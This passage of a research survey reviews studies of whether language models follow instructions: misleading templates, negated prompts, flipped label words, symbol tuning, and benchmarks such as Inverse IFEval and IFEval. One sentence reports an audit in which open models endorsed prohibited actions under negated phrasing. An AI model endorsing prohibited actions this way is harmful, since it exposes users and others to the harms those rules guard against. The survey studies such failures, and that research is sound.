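With labelled examples, no model did significantly better with a proper instruction than with an irrelevant remark. This answers Webson and Pavlick's question of whether instructions help models learn a task faster, as they help people. It is weak evidence about whether models obey instructions, because the labelled examples already define the task. If the question in the template is about sports news but the labels keep matching the inference answer, a good learner should stop taking the question literally.

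The zero-shot results are more informative because only the template indicates the task. They exist only for the T0 family, since the models without instruction tuning scored barely above chance with every template. On average, T0++ distinguished all the kinds of template. Yet it scored 78% both with "Are we justified in saying" and with a template that asked whether the hypothesis was grammatically correct. All the hypotheses were grammatical, so a model following the grammar instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

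A high score is evidence that a model followed an instruction only if a model that ignored it would have scored lower. T0++ scored 78% with both the right instruction and the wrong one, so its score with the right one could come entirely from a tendency to treat two sentences and a question as an inference problem. This result doesn't rule out that T0++ follows some instructions, or that it follows an instruction only when it fits that tendency.

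Webson and Pavlick considered two other explanations. The first was that models understand the instruction but lack the skill for inference, which would keep all scores low and close together. This could explain the zero-shot results of the untuned models, but not a model that scores 78%. The second was that models ignore the template altogether. An empty template would then do as well as any other, but it did worse for nearly every model, so the added text clearly had some effect, although not necessarily through its meaning. Punctuation alone made a large difference to scores with the irrelevant templates. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no" or "cat" and "dog", mattered more than the choice of template.

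### People with the same templates

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with a useless instruction. They found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ did, when the only text between the two sentences was a complaint about inflections in Middle English. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, dropped those who had clicked through too quickly, and kept 504. Each worker saw only one test item, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. With the Middle English remark, people scored 79% on inference. T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model, both scored 83%, while GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 67%.

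These items were deliberately easy, so the 79% is not directly comparable with the earlier 72%. But good performance with an irrelevant template can't count against a model if people also perform well with one. Without a usable instruction, people and models both seem to answer the most natural question about the two sentences.

The misleading templates did reveal a difference between people and models, because the source texts were better chosen. Webson and colleagues used only pairs for which the inference answer was the opposite of the answer to the template's literal question. A participant who follows the template therefore scores 0% on inference, and one who ignores it scores 100%. In the original study the two answers were often the same, as when a true inference was also a fair paraphrase.

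People mostly did what the template said. T0++ and Flan-T5 mostly judged inference whatever it asked, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern but inconsistent. When the template asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people followed it on every item, while GPT-4 and T0++ gave the inference answer on all five. Each misleading template had only five items, so the score for a single template is weak evidence, and the pattern over all ten is more reliable.

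Each worker also answered four control questions to check that they could do both inference and the literal tasks. Workers who got every literal control question right had followed the misleading templates even more strictly. The workers' low inference scores therefore came from following the templates, not from trouble with inference. The models had no equivalent check on the literal tasks, so a model that answered the inference question might have been unable to judge paraphrases.

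A small pilot with students also supports the cautious reading of the few-shot results, because it suggests that people too can learn to disregard an instruction when labelled examples contradict it. Each student answered 32 items, and some saw the correct inference label after every answer. One student who had the paraphrase template and saw these labels soon worked out that the real task was inference and ignored the template's wording. One of those told to judge grammar also worked it out, while another stayed confused.

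### Negated instructions

A negated instruction is a clearer test than an irrelevant one because it has a definite correct response that differs from the usual one. In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) took 300 items from each of nine question-answering and sentence-completion datasets. They gave models each item once with its original prompt and once with a negated prompt that asked for a wrong answer.

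Larger models did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones. This was true of base models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT, models given worked examples in the prompt, and models fine-tuned on negated prompts. The average of the two scores stayed near 50%, leaving a gap of 31.3% between the models and a group of 13-year-olds.

This result, known as inverse scaling, could occur if models of every size ignore the negation, rather than getting worse at understanding it as they grow. Suppose each item has two options and a model picks the right one with probability *p*. If it ignores the negation, it picks the same option under the negated prompt and scores 1 − *p*. A small model with *p* = 0.6 gets 40% on negated prompts, and a large one with *p* = 0.9 gets 10%. Both are equally insensitive to the negation, and the larger one scores lower only because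 it knows more answers. Each model's average across the original and negated prompts is (*p* + 1 − *p*)/2, or 50%.

The average removes the effect of knowledge, so it is a better measure than the negated score. The two separate scores are still necessary, because a model that guesses at random on both prompts also averages 50%.

Later studies disagree about whether instruction tuning helps models handle negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models did no better, or even worse, on six negation benchmarks, and that only instruction tuning helped. Jang, Ye and Seo found no such improvement in InstructGPT. The tests may differ too much to compare, since understanding "not" in a sentence is a different task from giving a wrong answer on purpose. Negation still causes errors in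 recent models. The same 2026 paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that many earlier tests measured how a model handles negation without also checking whether it knew the facts. A wrong answer to a negated question could therefore come from mishandling the negation or from not knowing the fact. To tell these apart, a test needs to include each question in both its affirmative and negated forms.

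*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) includes this control. It gives small language models items from three multiple-choice datasets and changes only the instruction line, from "Answer the multiple-choice question correctly" to the same sentence ending in "incorrectly". Each version has three phrasings per task. The paper concludes that evaluations should report separate scores for task skill and instruction following.

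The separation matters even more with several options than with two. When the instruction is to answer a four-option question incorrectly, a model that guesses at random succeeds 75% of the time, so it can appear to follow the instruction without knowing the answer. The informative items are those the model answers correctly under the normal instruction. If it also answers them correctly under the negated instruction, it has clearly failed to comply.

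Reasoning models have also been tested on negated questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) varied how long Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini reasoned before answering NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with a negation added. The models' accuracy stayed flat as reasoning length changed. This rules out a strong effect of reasoning length but does not show how well the models handled negation, since accuracy could stay flat at any level.

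A model can register an instruction and still fail to comply with it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes this point about instructions that forbid something. If a ban makes the forbidden output less likely but does not eliminate it, the model has registered the ban to some degree, even when it breaks it. Detecting this requires a baseline without the ban, which the Turking Test lacked.

### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

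Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instruction during instruction tuning, whereas the tests described so far changed it afterward. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on the Super-NaturalInstructions dataset. In one version of the data, they cut each task definition down to its permitted answers. For example, in one task the model must find the sentence that makes a short story implausible and answer 1 or 2. The stripped definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks with free-form answers, they removed the definition entirely.

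Models trained and tested on stripped definitions did almost as well as models given the original definitions, on both classification and free-form tasks. LLaMA-7B, a larger model, lost about 2.6 points of exact match on classification and 3 points of ROUGE-L on free-form tasks.

Kung and Peng then compared the scores with random guessing. Before instruction tuning, only 27% of the T5 model's responses to classification tasks were permitted labels, and 12.78% were correct. Training on one instance from each of more than 700 tasks raised these figures to 97% and 43%. But picking a permitted label at random gives 42.6% accuracy, so nearly all of this gain could come from learning to answer with a permitted label. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%, so further training taught the model something beyond the answer format.

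The same problem had distorted a comparison between T0 and a Tk-Instruct model. T0 scored 34.0% on these classification tasks, below random guessing, because only 65% of its responses were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted both models to those labels, T0 rose to 51.3% and overtook Tk-Instruct, which scored 47.1%, so T0's apparent weakness at the tasks had mostly been a failure to follow the answer format.

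Corrupting the worked examples gave a more mixed result. Kung and Peng replaced the correct example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. This made almost no difference to the trained model with up to 50 instances per task, while correct examples had a slight advantage with 200. Wrong examples at test time, however, lowered the scores of all the models, so even those trained on wrong examples evidently used the content of the examples in their prompts. The drop was largest on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", where an example shows which relation to apply.

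There is a gap in the evidence on definitions. The T5 prompts with stripped definitions still contained two correct worked examples, which show the model what to do. Wang and colleagues' own tests show how much this matters. They trained and tested versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on different parts of the instructions:

| Contents of the prompt besides the source text | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
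| Task name | 21.2 |
| Definition | 45.0 |
| Two worked examples | 49.3 |
| Definition and two worked examples | 54.3 |

The definition adds 24 points to a bare task name but only 5 to a pair of examples. Kung and Peng removed the definition in the setting where it contributes least. Their result shows that a model with good examples can largely do without a definition, but it doesn't show how well a model follows a definition given alone.

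Some definitions also matter more than others. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, labelled every sentence in the dataset's definitions by its content and retrained models with one kind of content removed each time. These prompts also kept two examples. The table gives ROUGE-L on classification tasks for a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Definition in the prompt | ROUGE-L |
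|---|---|
| Full | 70.8 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 64.9 |
| Without explanations of the labels | 61.3 |
| Without any label information | 55.3 |
| Words in random order | 64.1 |
| Only the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels | 73.4 |
| None | 55.6 |
| (Picking a label at random) | 53.4 |

Much of the definition's value comes from its information about the labels, which is consistent with Kung and Peng's results. A scrambled definition worked better than no definition, so the mere presence of certain words helps. A short form with four fields worked slightly better than the full prose definition.

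But the effect of explaining the labels is harder to attribute to format alone. Removing the explanations lowered this model's score by 9.5 points, although it could still see the labels. When a test task used labels that the model knew from training, removing the list of labels made no difference, but removing the explanations lowered the score by 13.2 points on average. A model that had only learned to produce permitted labels would have scored the same without the explanations, so this one apparently needed to read what "yes" or "no" meant in the task at hand.

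Kung and Peng's stripped definitions also lacked these explanations, yet their T5 model's score hardly fell. Model size may partly explain this, since Yin and colleagues' 770-million-parameter model lost only 2.8 points without the explanations. But size can't fully explain it, because the larger LLaMA-7B also lost little, although Kung and Peng measured that loss by exact match rather than word overlap.

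The kind of training seems to matter too. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca without training it further. This 2023 model had been trained on 52,000 varied instructions instead of templated datasets. Stripping the definitions lowered its classification score from 45.1% to 41.7%, but on free-form tasks its ROUGE-L fell from 44.4 to 34.8. The prompt included an example both times, so the larger drop is fairly good evidence that Alpaca used the definitions of the free-form tasks.

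*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) returned to the question with newer instruction-tuned models and multiple-choice tests. One experiment removed the instruction but kept the question and options, to see whether models could infer the task. Another kept the instruction but removed the text of the options, so models could only name a label. Picking any valid label would have scored about as well as chance, but the models often did worse, which suggests that many of their responses were not valid labels. An ordinary multiple-choice score can hide this weakness, because models can tell what to do from the question and list of options.

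## 2023–2026: Asking for an answer other than the usual one

A model that picks the right option in a multiple-choice question may be following the instruction or just doing what it usually does. To tell which, researchers can keep the source text and its known label but ask for an unusual response, such as the word "negative" for a positive film review. A model that ignores the instruction will normally write "positive", which a program can easily detect.

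The model also has to judge the review, so each response has two possible explanations:

| Response to the positive review | If the model judged the review correctly | If it misjudged the review |
|---|---|---|
| "negative" | it followed the instruction | it ignored the instruction |
| "positive" | it ignored the instruction | it followed the instruction |

Researchers also ask the model for the usual label to find out which reviews it can judge. Jang, Ye and Seo paired negated prompts with normal ones in this way in 2022. Later researchers specified the unusual response more exactly.

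### Usual, arbitrary and flipped label words

Li and colleagues used nine datasets with two labels each. Three are about sentiment or emotion, three about natural language inference, two about whether two texts mean the same, and one about whether a film description is subjective. The twelve verbalizers, which set the word the model must output for each label, fall into three groups, shown here for film reviews:

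| Group | Word for a positive review / word for a negative one |
|---|---|
| Natural | positive/negative, 1/0, yes/no |
| Neutral | foo/bar, bar/foo, sfo/lax, lax/sfo, lake/river, river/lake |
| Unnatural | negative/positive, 0/1, no/yes |

Every neutral pair appears in both orders. A model that faintly associates "lake" with praise therefore gains nothing on average.

Li and colleagues tested four families of instruction-tuned models from 2022 and 2023, without giving them worked examples. Larger models generally did better with both natural and neutral words. OpenAI's strongest models (text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4) did almost equally well with both, so they could express a judgement using whatever arbitrary word the instruction specified.

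With unnatural words, OPT-IML got worse as it grew from 1.3 to 30 billion parameters, while Flan-T5, tested from 80 million to 11 billion, got worse and then partly recovered. Both scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. Vicuna and the OpenAI models improved with size, but ChatGPT still scored 11.8 points lower with unnatural words than with natural ones, and GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower.

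Of the unnatural verbalizers, flipped label names, such as "negative" for positive, were the hardest for the largest model in each family. Swapping "yes" and "no" was easier, and swapping 1 and 0 was easier still. The next table gives average accuracy over the nine datasets for slightly later versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Usual names | Usual names, 4 examples | Flipped names | Flipped names, 4 examples |
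|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.8% | 85.1% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4 | 89.4% | 91.7% | 58.4% | 88.4% |

The results for separate datasets suggest that GPT-4 was not guessing, even though its 58.4% average is close to chance. The average combines datasets where GPT-4 nearly always complied with datasets where it almost never did. In the main experiments, GPT-4 lost only 5 points on film reviews when the names were flipped, and ChatGPT gained one. On SICK, an inference dataset, GPT-4 fell by 99 points and ChatGPT by 96. To fall that far, GPT-4 must have judged at least 99% of the sentence pairs correctly under the usual names, so it had the skill but still wrote the usual label almost every time after the flip.

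Li and colleagues suggest that flipping labels is harder for inference than for sentiment because inference takes more reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that found the two steps difficult would probably make scattered errors and score closer to 50% than to zero. Results also differed between the two datasets that test whether sentences mean the same thing. Both models handled flipped labels on pairs of Quora questions, but only GPT-4 did on pairs of news sentences, where it beat ChatGPT by 53 points.

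However, when Li and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, ChatGPT and GPT-4 improved greatly on the inference datasets and clearly beat chance overall. A model that reasons can write down its judgement and then translate it, whereas a model that answers directly must do both before its first word. On sentiment there was little room to improve, and ChatGPT got worse on all three datasets. Even with reasoning, ChatGPT scored 16.8 points lower, and GPT-4 24.3 points lower, than when they answered directly with the usual names. The largest Flan-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models still scored below chance.

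Four worked examples almost closed the gap for GPT-4 but hardly helped ChatGPT. GPT-4 could evidently apply the flipped mapping, but often didn't when given only the written instruction. Since the examples show the flipped labels in use, GPT-4 could also have learned the mapping from them instead of following the instruction.

Li and colleagues assume that people would follow these instructions easily, but they did not test this on people. A similar assumption by Webson and Pavlick about useless instructions turned out to be wrong. An instruction to write "negative" for a positive review looks like a typing error, and some people might silently correct it.

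### How training affects the habit

Worked examples in a prompt can contradict a model's usual answer without any written instruction. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels in the examples but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that learned from the examples would score low. With every label flipped, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing, because they had stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings but had not adopted the new ones.

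Instruction tuning can strengthen a model's habit of giving the usual answer. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that base models could follow flipped labels in examples to some extent, and that instruction tuning weakened this ability. Instruction-tuned models of every size scored far below chance when graded against the flipped labels. The paper proposes symbol tuning, which trains a model on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the model can't rely on the labels' ordinary meaning. This raised scores to chance or slightly above, with much better results on a few datasets.

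A recent test applies the same idea to written definitions. The task in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) is to label what a speaker wants, with a prompt that defines each label. The test then reassigns the definitions to different label names. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F-scores of the labels:

| Training | Usual definitions | Reassigned definitions |
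|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.630 | 0.105 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.772 | 0.165 |
| Symbol tuning | 0.692 | 0.326 |

Symbol-tuned models scored lower than instruction-tuned models on the usual definitions but about twice as high on the reassigned ones. Choosing a model by its score on the usual definitions would therefore have favored the one whose answers depended less on the definitions.

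Training on images can also damage instruction following, even when the test contains no images. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, connected a vision system to Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the combined models on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a common dataset of questions about images. They ran verbalizer manipulation on the same nine text datasets, and scores fell whether the label words were natural, neutral or unnatural.

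The responses suggest that the fall with natural words came from the format of the answers, since it can't come from a conflict with the usual labels. The template allowed only the label, but the model trained on images would write a whole sentence saying that the review was positive. LLaVA-Instruct-150K contains no explicit instructions about output format, so the model had probably learned to answer in sentences.

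Shiono and colleagues compared recall with F-score to distinguish wrong labels from extra words. Suppose the expected answer is "positive" and the model writes "The movie review is positive." The scorer drops "the", which leaves four words. Precision is 1/4 because one of the four matches, recall is 1 because the response contains the whole expected answer, and the F-score that combines them is 0.4. Low F-scores with high recall therefore suggest a format problem.

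Adding 5,000 examples with format instructions, about 3% of the combined training data, raised the F-scores of both models. The Llama 3.1 model's recall barely changed, from 66.9% to 67.4%, so most of its improvement came from leaving out extra words. The Llama 2 model's recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so it also produced the expected label more often.

These measures can give too much credit when the label names are flipped. Three of the nine datasets use a label and its negation, such as "entailment" and "not entailment". If the expected answer is "not entailment" and the model writes "entailment", it has ignored the flip but still gets an F-score of 0.67 because one word matches. Recall also gives full credit to a response that mentions both labels. The exact-match score that Shiono and colleagues define avoids both problems, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong label from a wordy answer.

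### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina asked models for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, the opposite sentiment of a text, and twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each task used three datasets and three wordings. They tested Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with greedy decoding and reasoning turned off.

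Their measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR), counts only the items that a model answers correctly under the standard instruction:

IFFR = P(true answer under the altered instruction | true answer under the standard instruction)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, it still gives the right answer to 20 of those 80. The failure rate counts only those 80 questions, so it is 20/80, or 25%. But a model that chose at random among four options would also get 25%. Only a rate well below 25% would show that the model is avoiding the right answer rather than choosing at random, and a rate well above 25% suggests that it still tends to give the usual answer. With two sentiment labels, random choice would give a failure rate of 50%.

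The restriction to solved items matters because a model that misjudges a text and then follows the instruction to reverse its answer will give the true label, which looks like a failure to follow the instruction. On a dataset of social media posts and similar short texts, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the true sentiment for 9.99% of texts when told to give the opposite, but its failure rate, which counts only solved items, was 2.74%. Most of the 9.99% were texts that it had misjudged.

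The restriction is an imperfect test of knowledge because a model can guess correctly. The smallest model correctly answered 65% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, about 18% of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

The table gives failure rates in percent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Dataset and request | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
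|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading): wrong option | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge (science): wrong option | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews): opposite sentiment | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank (news): opposite sentiment | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic): double the answer | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
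| MultiArith (arithmetic): double the answer | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

On RACE-Middle, the two smallest models almost always repeated the correct option, and the largest almost always avoided it. This is the opposite of the trend Jang, Ye and Seo found in 2022, when larger models did worse on negated prompts. But compliance did not improve steadily with size. The 2B model failed more often than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice datasets, and the 9B model failed more often than the 4B model on two of the three sentiment datasets.

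A good part of this irregularity comes from the wording. For the 9B model on FinancialPhraseBank, the standard deviation over the three wordings was 47 points, so the best and worst wordings differed by more than 80 points. The model's average of 57% is therefore a poor guide to how it responds to any one wording. One of the three was "Classify the sentiment of the following text, then return the opposite sentiment." A model could take this as a request to state the true sentiment first, although a later line in the prompt allows only one word.

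On the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, Farajidizaji and Raina compared the model's scores for the permitted first tokens, either the four option letters or the two sentiment labels, and took the highest as its answer instead of letting it write freely. This makes the standard and altered instructions easy to compare, but it hides format errors, because a model that would have written a refusal, an explanation or both labels still gets a valid answer. The model also can't write out the intermediate step that helped GPT-4 with flipped labels, even though several versions of the instruction told it to work out the correct answer first.

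On the arithmetic tasks, the models wrote full responses, and a program extracted the final number. The failure rate here counts only responses that repeat the original answer. If a model is told to double an answer of 12 and returns 26, it has not followed the instruction, but the response doesn't count as a failure. A low failure rate on arithmetic therefore doesn't mean that the model doubled the answers correctly.

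This could partly explain the odd result on MultiArith. The 27B model solved 97.04% of the problems under the standard instruction, compared with 78.33% for the 9B model, yet it returned the undoubled answer more than three times as often. The variation between wordings is too small to explain the difference. But the 9B model was worse at arithmetic and may have returned more numbers that were neither the original answer nor its double. Scoring the responses against the doubled answer would show whether it did. The rates for the smallest models on MultiArith are unreliable because the dataset has only 180 problems, of which the 0.8B model solved about 16 and the 2B model about 11.

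### Habits of style and problem solving

Instruction tuning also teaches habits unrelated to labels, such as commenting code or arranging advice in lists. For *Inverse IFEval* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese universities looked for such habits in training data and wrote instructions that go against them. Experts wrote the first questions, models generated more from these, and experts reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and is less strictly templated than verbalizer manipulation. Language models grade the responses. Their accuracy against human-checked scores rose from 88% to 98% after the developers improved the grading prompts and chose the best grader for each type of question.

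The next table describes the eight question types and gives English scores for two versions of Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model. The "Thinking" version reasons before it answers and the "Instruct" version does not.

| Type | Example of what the model must do | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | notice that no listed option is right | 34.81 | 5.93 |
| Intentional flaws | include an exact number of typing errors | 35.66 | 56.59 |
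| Code without comments | write a working command with no comments | 85.37 | 79.67 |
| Unusual formatting | give ten pieces of advice without lists or paragraphs | 21.72 | 57.91 |
| Deliberate errors | get exactly five of ten easy questions right | 21.86 | 58.42 |
| Misleading resemblance | answer a trivial question that looks like a standard problem | 46.75 | 40.26 |
| Changed instructions | follow only the last of several requests | 59.26 | 64.81 |
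| Counterfactual text | answer from a passage that contains a false claim | 51.85 | 68.52 |
| Overall | | 40.28 | 54.22 |

*Inverse IFEval* concludes that reasoning helps models overcome their habits. In this pair, the version that reasons did better on five types in English, with the largest gains on deliberate errors and unusual formatting, but much worse on question correction in both languages.

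Unlike the other tests, question correction uses prompts with no unusual instruction. One question asks how many televisions two workshops produce in 20 days if they make 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The model gets credit for pointing out the mistake, although the format implies that it should pick an option. In a similar question about the weight of a cup, Claude Opus 4 correctly calculated 75 grams and found that this was not among the options, but still followed the multiple-choice format and chose 45.

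Other published errors have different causes. Claude Opus 4, told to put three typing errors in a sentence, put in four. It overcame the habit of correct spelling but miscounted. GPT-OSS-120B, told to "strictly avoid using bullet point format", wrote a numbered list. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although a numbered list arguably contains no bullet points. ByteDance's Doubao-1.6 failed more clearly when it was told to answer exactly one of five easy questions correctly and got all five right.

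In the original 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 75.66 in English and 76.52 in Chinese. ByteDance's model developers, whose group also helped create the benchmark, have published newer scores. Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 78.9 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. GPT-5 averaged about 75 across the two languages in the original paper, so the same model's score can differ by around four points between evaluations. Bytedance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3 for the newer GPT-5.2. Larger models did not consistently score higher. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 mini scored 74.8, slightly above GPT-5.2, but ByteDance's Seed2.0 Mini scored 69.3, well below Seed2.0 Pro's 78.9.

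*Inverse IFEval* argues that models could do much better with suitable training. Counting the best of 32 responses to each question, four of five models scored near or above 90. However, a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 90% of the time. The models can therefore produce good responses, but some of these may be rare.

### Control over habits or skill at odd requests

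A model that fails these tasks may have poor control over its habits, in which case some of its successes on ordinary tasks may also come from habit. Or it may just handle odd requests badly, which would matter little to most users.

Li and colleagues' results with neutral words support the second reading. GPT-4 did almost as well with "foo" and "bar" as with the usual labels, so a user who wanted arbitrary codes would have had little trouble in 2023. It failed mainly when the required word already had the opposite meaning in the task. Developers also have good reasons to train models to answer correctly, so a model that resists giving wrong answers may be working as intended. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues on instructions to underperform deliberately. It attributes the failures to trained habits rather than misunderstanding.

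*Inverse IFEval* defends its unusual requests by comparing them to the puzzles in IQ tests, which people rarely meet in daily life. Psychologists use IQ tests because the scores predict performance at other things, but the paper offers no comparable evidence for its benchmark. It does compare models' rankings with those on IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen3-235B-Instruct came fifth on IFEval and 15th on *Inverse IFEval*. The two benchmarks evidently measure different things, but the rankings don't show which better predicts how a model treats everyday instructions.

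The better argument for control over habits is that some of these requests are ordinary, such as asking for code without comments or advice without a list. Organisations also define categories in their own way, so a model that relies on the label name instead of the definition will misclassify their data. The reassigned definitions are an extreme version of this problem, and the fall from 0.772 to 0.165 suggests that instruction tuning alone doesn't solve it.

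Researchers can also look for ordinary requests that conflict with a particular model's habits. *ReFormBench* (2026) first has each model answer a question freely, then uses that response to choose format requirements the model would not have met anyway. The paper also describes Harness-IF, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents that withholds a rule to see what an agent does by default. Once researchers know a model's default behavior, they can test whether it will depart from that behavior without asking for anything as strange as a wrong answer.

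## 2023–2026: Conditions on the output that a program can check

When a model has to write "negative" for a positive review, only one response is correct. Everyday requests, such as one for an email of under 100 words, can usually be met in many ways. Checking these responses is harder than comparing two strings, because the program must find the words, sentences and paragraphs in text whose layout its designer could not predict.

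### IFEval and its four scores

The 541 prompts that Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2023 make up IFEval, a widely used benchmark. Each prompt contains one to three constraints. Unlike the Turking Test, IFEval has no source dataset. The blanks are in the constraints themselves, and the designer fills them with parameters such as a number, a keyword or a phrase. These are five of the 25 types:

| Group | Wording |
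|---|---|
| Keywords | In your response, the word {word} should appear {N} times. |
| Length | Answer with at least / around / at most {N} words. |
| Format | Your answer must contain exactly {N} bullet points. |
| Ending | Finish your response with this exact phrase {end_phrase}. |
| Punctuation | In your entire response, refrain from the use of any commas. |

Each type has its own checker. A prompt in this style could be *Write a short email about the committee meeting. Use at least 25 words and no commas, and finish with the exact phrase "See you on Tuesday."*

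Suppose a model replies with three lines. The first is "Sure, here is the email:". The second is "The committee meets on Tuesday afternoon in the small room upstairs. Please bring the minutes and a pen." The third is "See you on Tuesday." in bold, marked by two asterisks on each side.

| Constraint | Strict | Loose | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 25 words | pass | pass | the three lines have 27 words |
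| No commas | fail | pass | the only comma is in the first line |
| Exact ending | fail | pass | asterisks follow the phrase |

Under strict scoring, each checker runs on the unmodified response. Under loose scoring, it runs on eight versions of the response, which are the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. A constraint passes if any version meets it. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, here 1/3 under strict scoring and 3/3 under loose. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts with every constraint met, so this prompt fails under strict scoring and passes under loose.

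That success is questionable because no single version of the email meets all three constraints. Deleting the first line removes the comma but leaves only 22 words. Loose scoring still passes the email because a different version can satisfy each constraint.

The first results came from two 2023 models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, a small version of Google's PaLM 2:

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
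|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

Loose scoring raised GPT-4's prompt-level score by only 2.4 points and PaLM 2 S's by 3.9, so stray formatting and polite opening lines explain few of the failures.

By 2026 IFEval had become so easy that it no longer separated the best models. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *COMPLEXIF* that frontier models score nearly perfectly on it. Researchers have made newer tests harder by rewording the prompts (IFEval++), writing new types of constraint (IFBench), making single constraints more intricate, or putting more constraints in one prompt.

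### Target values from real text or from rules

Random constraints can conflict. Zhou and colleagues used a model to find and remove illogical prompts. *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by taking the parameter values from text people had already written.

COLLIE has a small grammar with two basic kinds of constraint. One limits a count, such as the number of words in a sentence, and the other fixes the text at a position, such as the third word. A designer combines these into a structure and leaves the values blank, for example "a sentence of *a* words, where word 3 is *b* and the last word is *c*". A program then fills in the values from a real sentence. "The committee met on Tuesday afternoon" gives 6, "met" and "afternoon", and fixed rules turn these into an instruction to write a six-word sentence whose third word is "met" and last word is "afternoon". The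 instruction can be satisfied because the original sentence already satisfies it.

If a condition's values are chosen at random, there is no guarantee that any text can satisfy it. Yao and colleagues point out that no grammatical two-word sentence begins with "The", and that a sentence of 1,928 words is possible but absurd. They instead took their values from Wikipedia, news articles and old books, and built 2,080 instances from 13 structures.

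In July 2023, GPT-4 met the constraints 50.9% of the time. It always succeeded when a sentence had to begin with a given word, but only 40–60% of the time when the sentence had to end with one. The two instructions are equally easy to understand, but a model writes from left to right, so it can write a required first word immediately, while a required last word has to fit the whole sentence before it. The last-word failures therefore look like a lack of skill rather than a failure to understand the instruction. All five models also had great trouble with exact character counts and with words at arbitrary positions.

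The checker identifies which constraint failed, so Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 this feedback and asked it to try again. After three more rounds its success rate levelled off at 66%, about the same as with five independent attempts and no feedback. Much of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) generates constraints from rules. Each rule is a triplet of a procedure (a path to some part of the response), a relation (a comparison) and a value (the target). For example, the path might lead to the second paragraph, then its last sentence, then that sentence's word count. With the relation "equals" and the value 6, a fixed sentence template could produce "The last sentence of the second paragraph must contain exactly 6 words." The checker follows the same path, counts the words and compares the count with 6. Because the instruction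 and the check come from the same rule, they are less likely to become mismatched.

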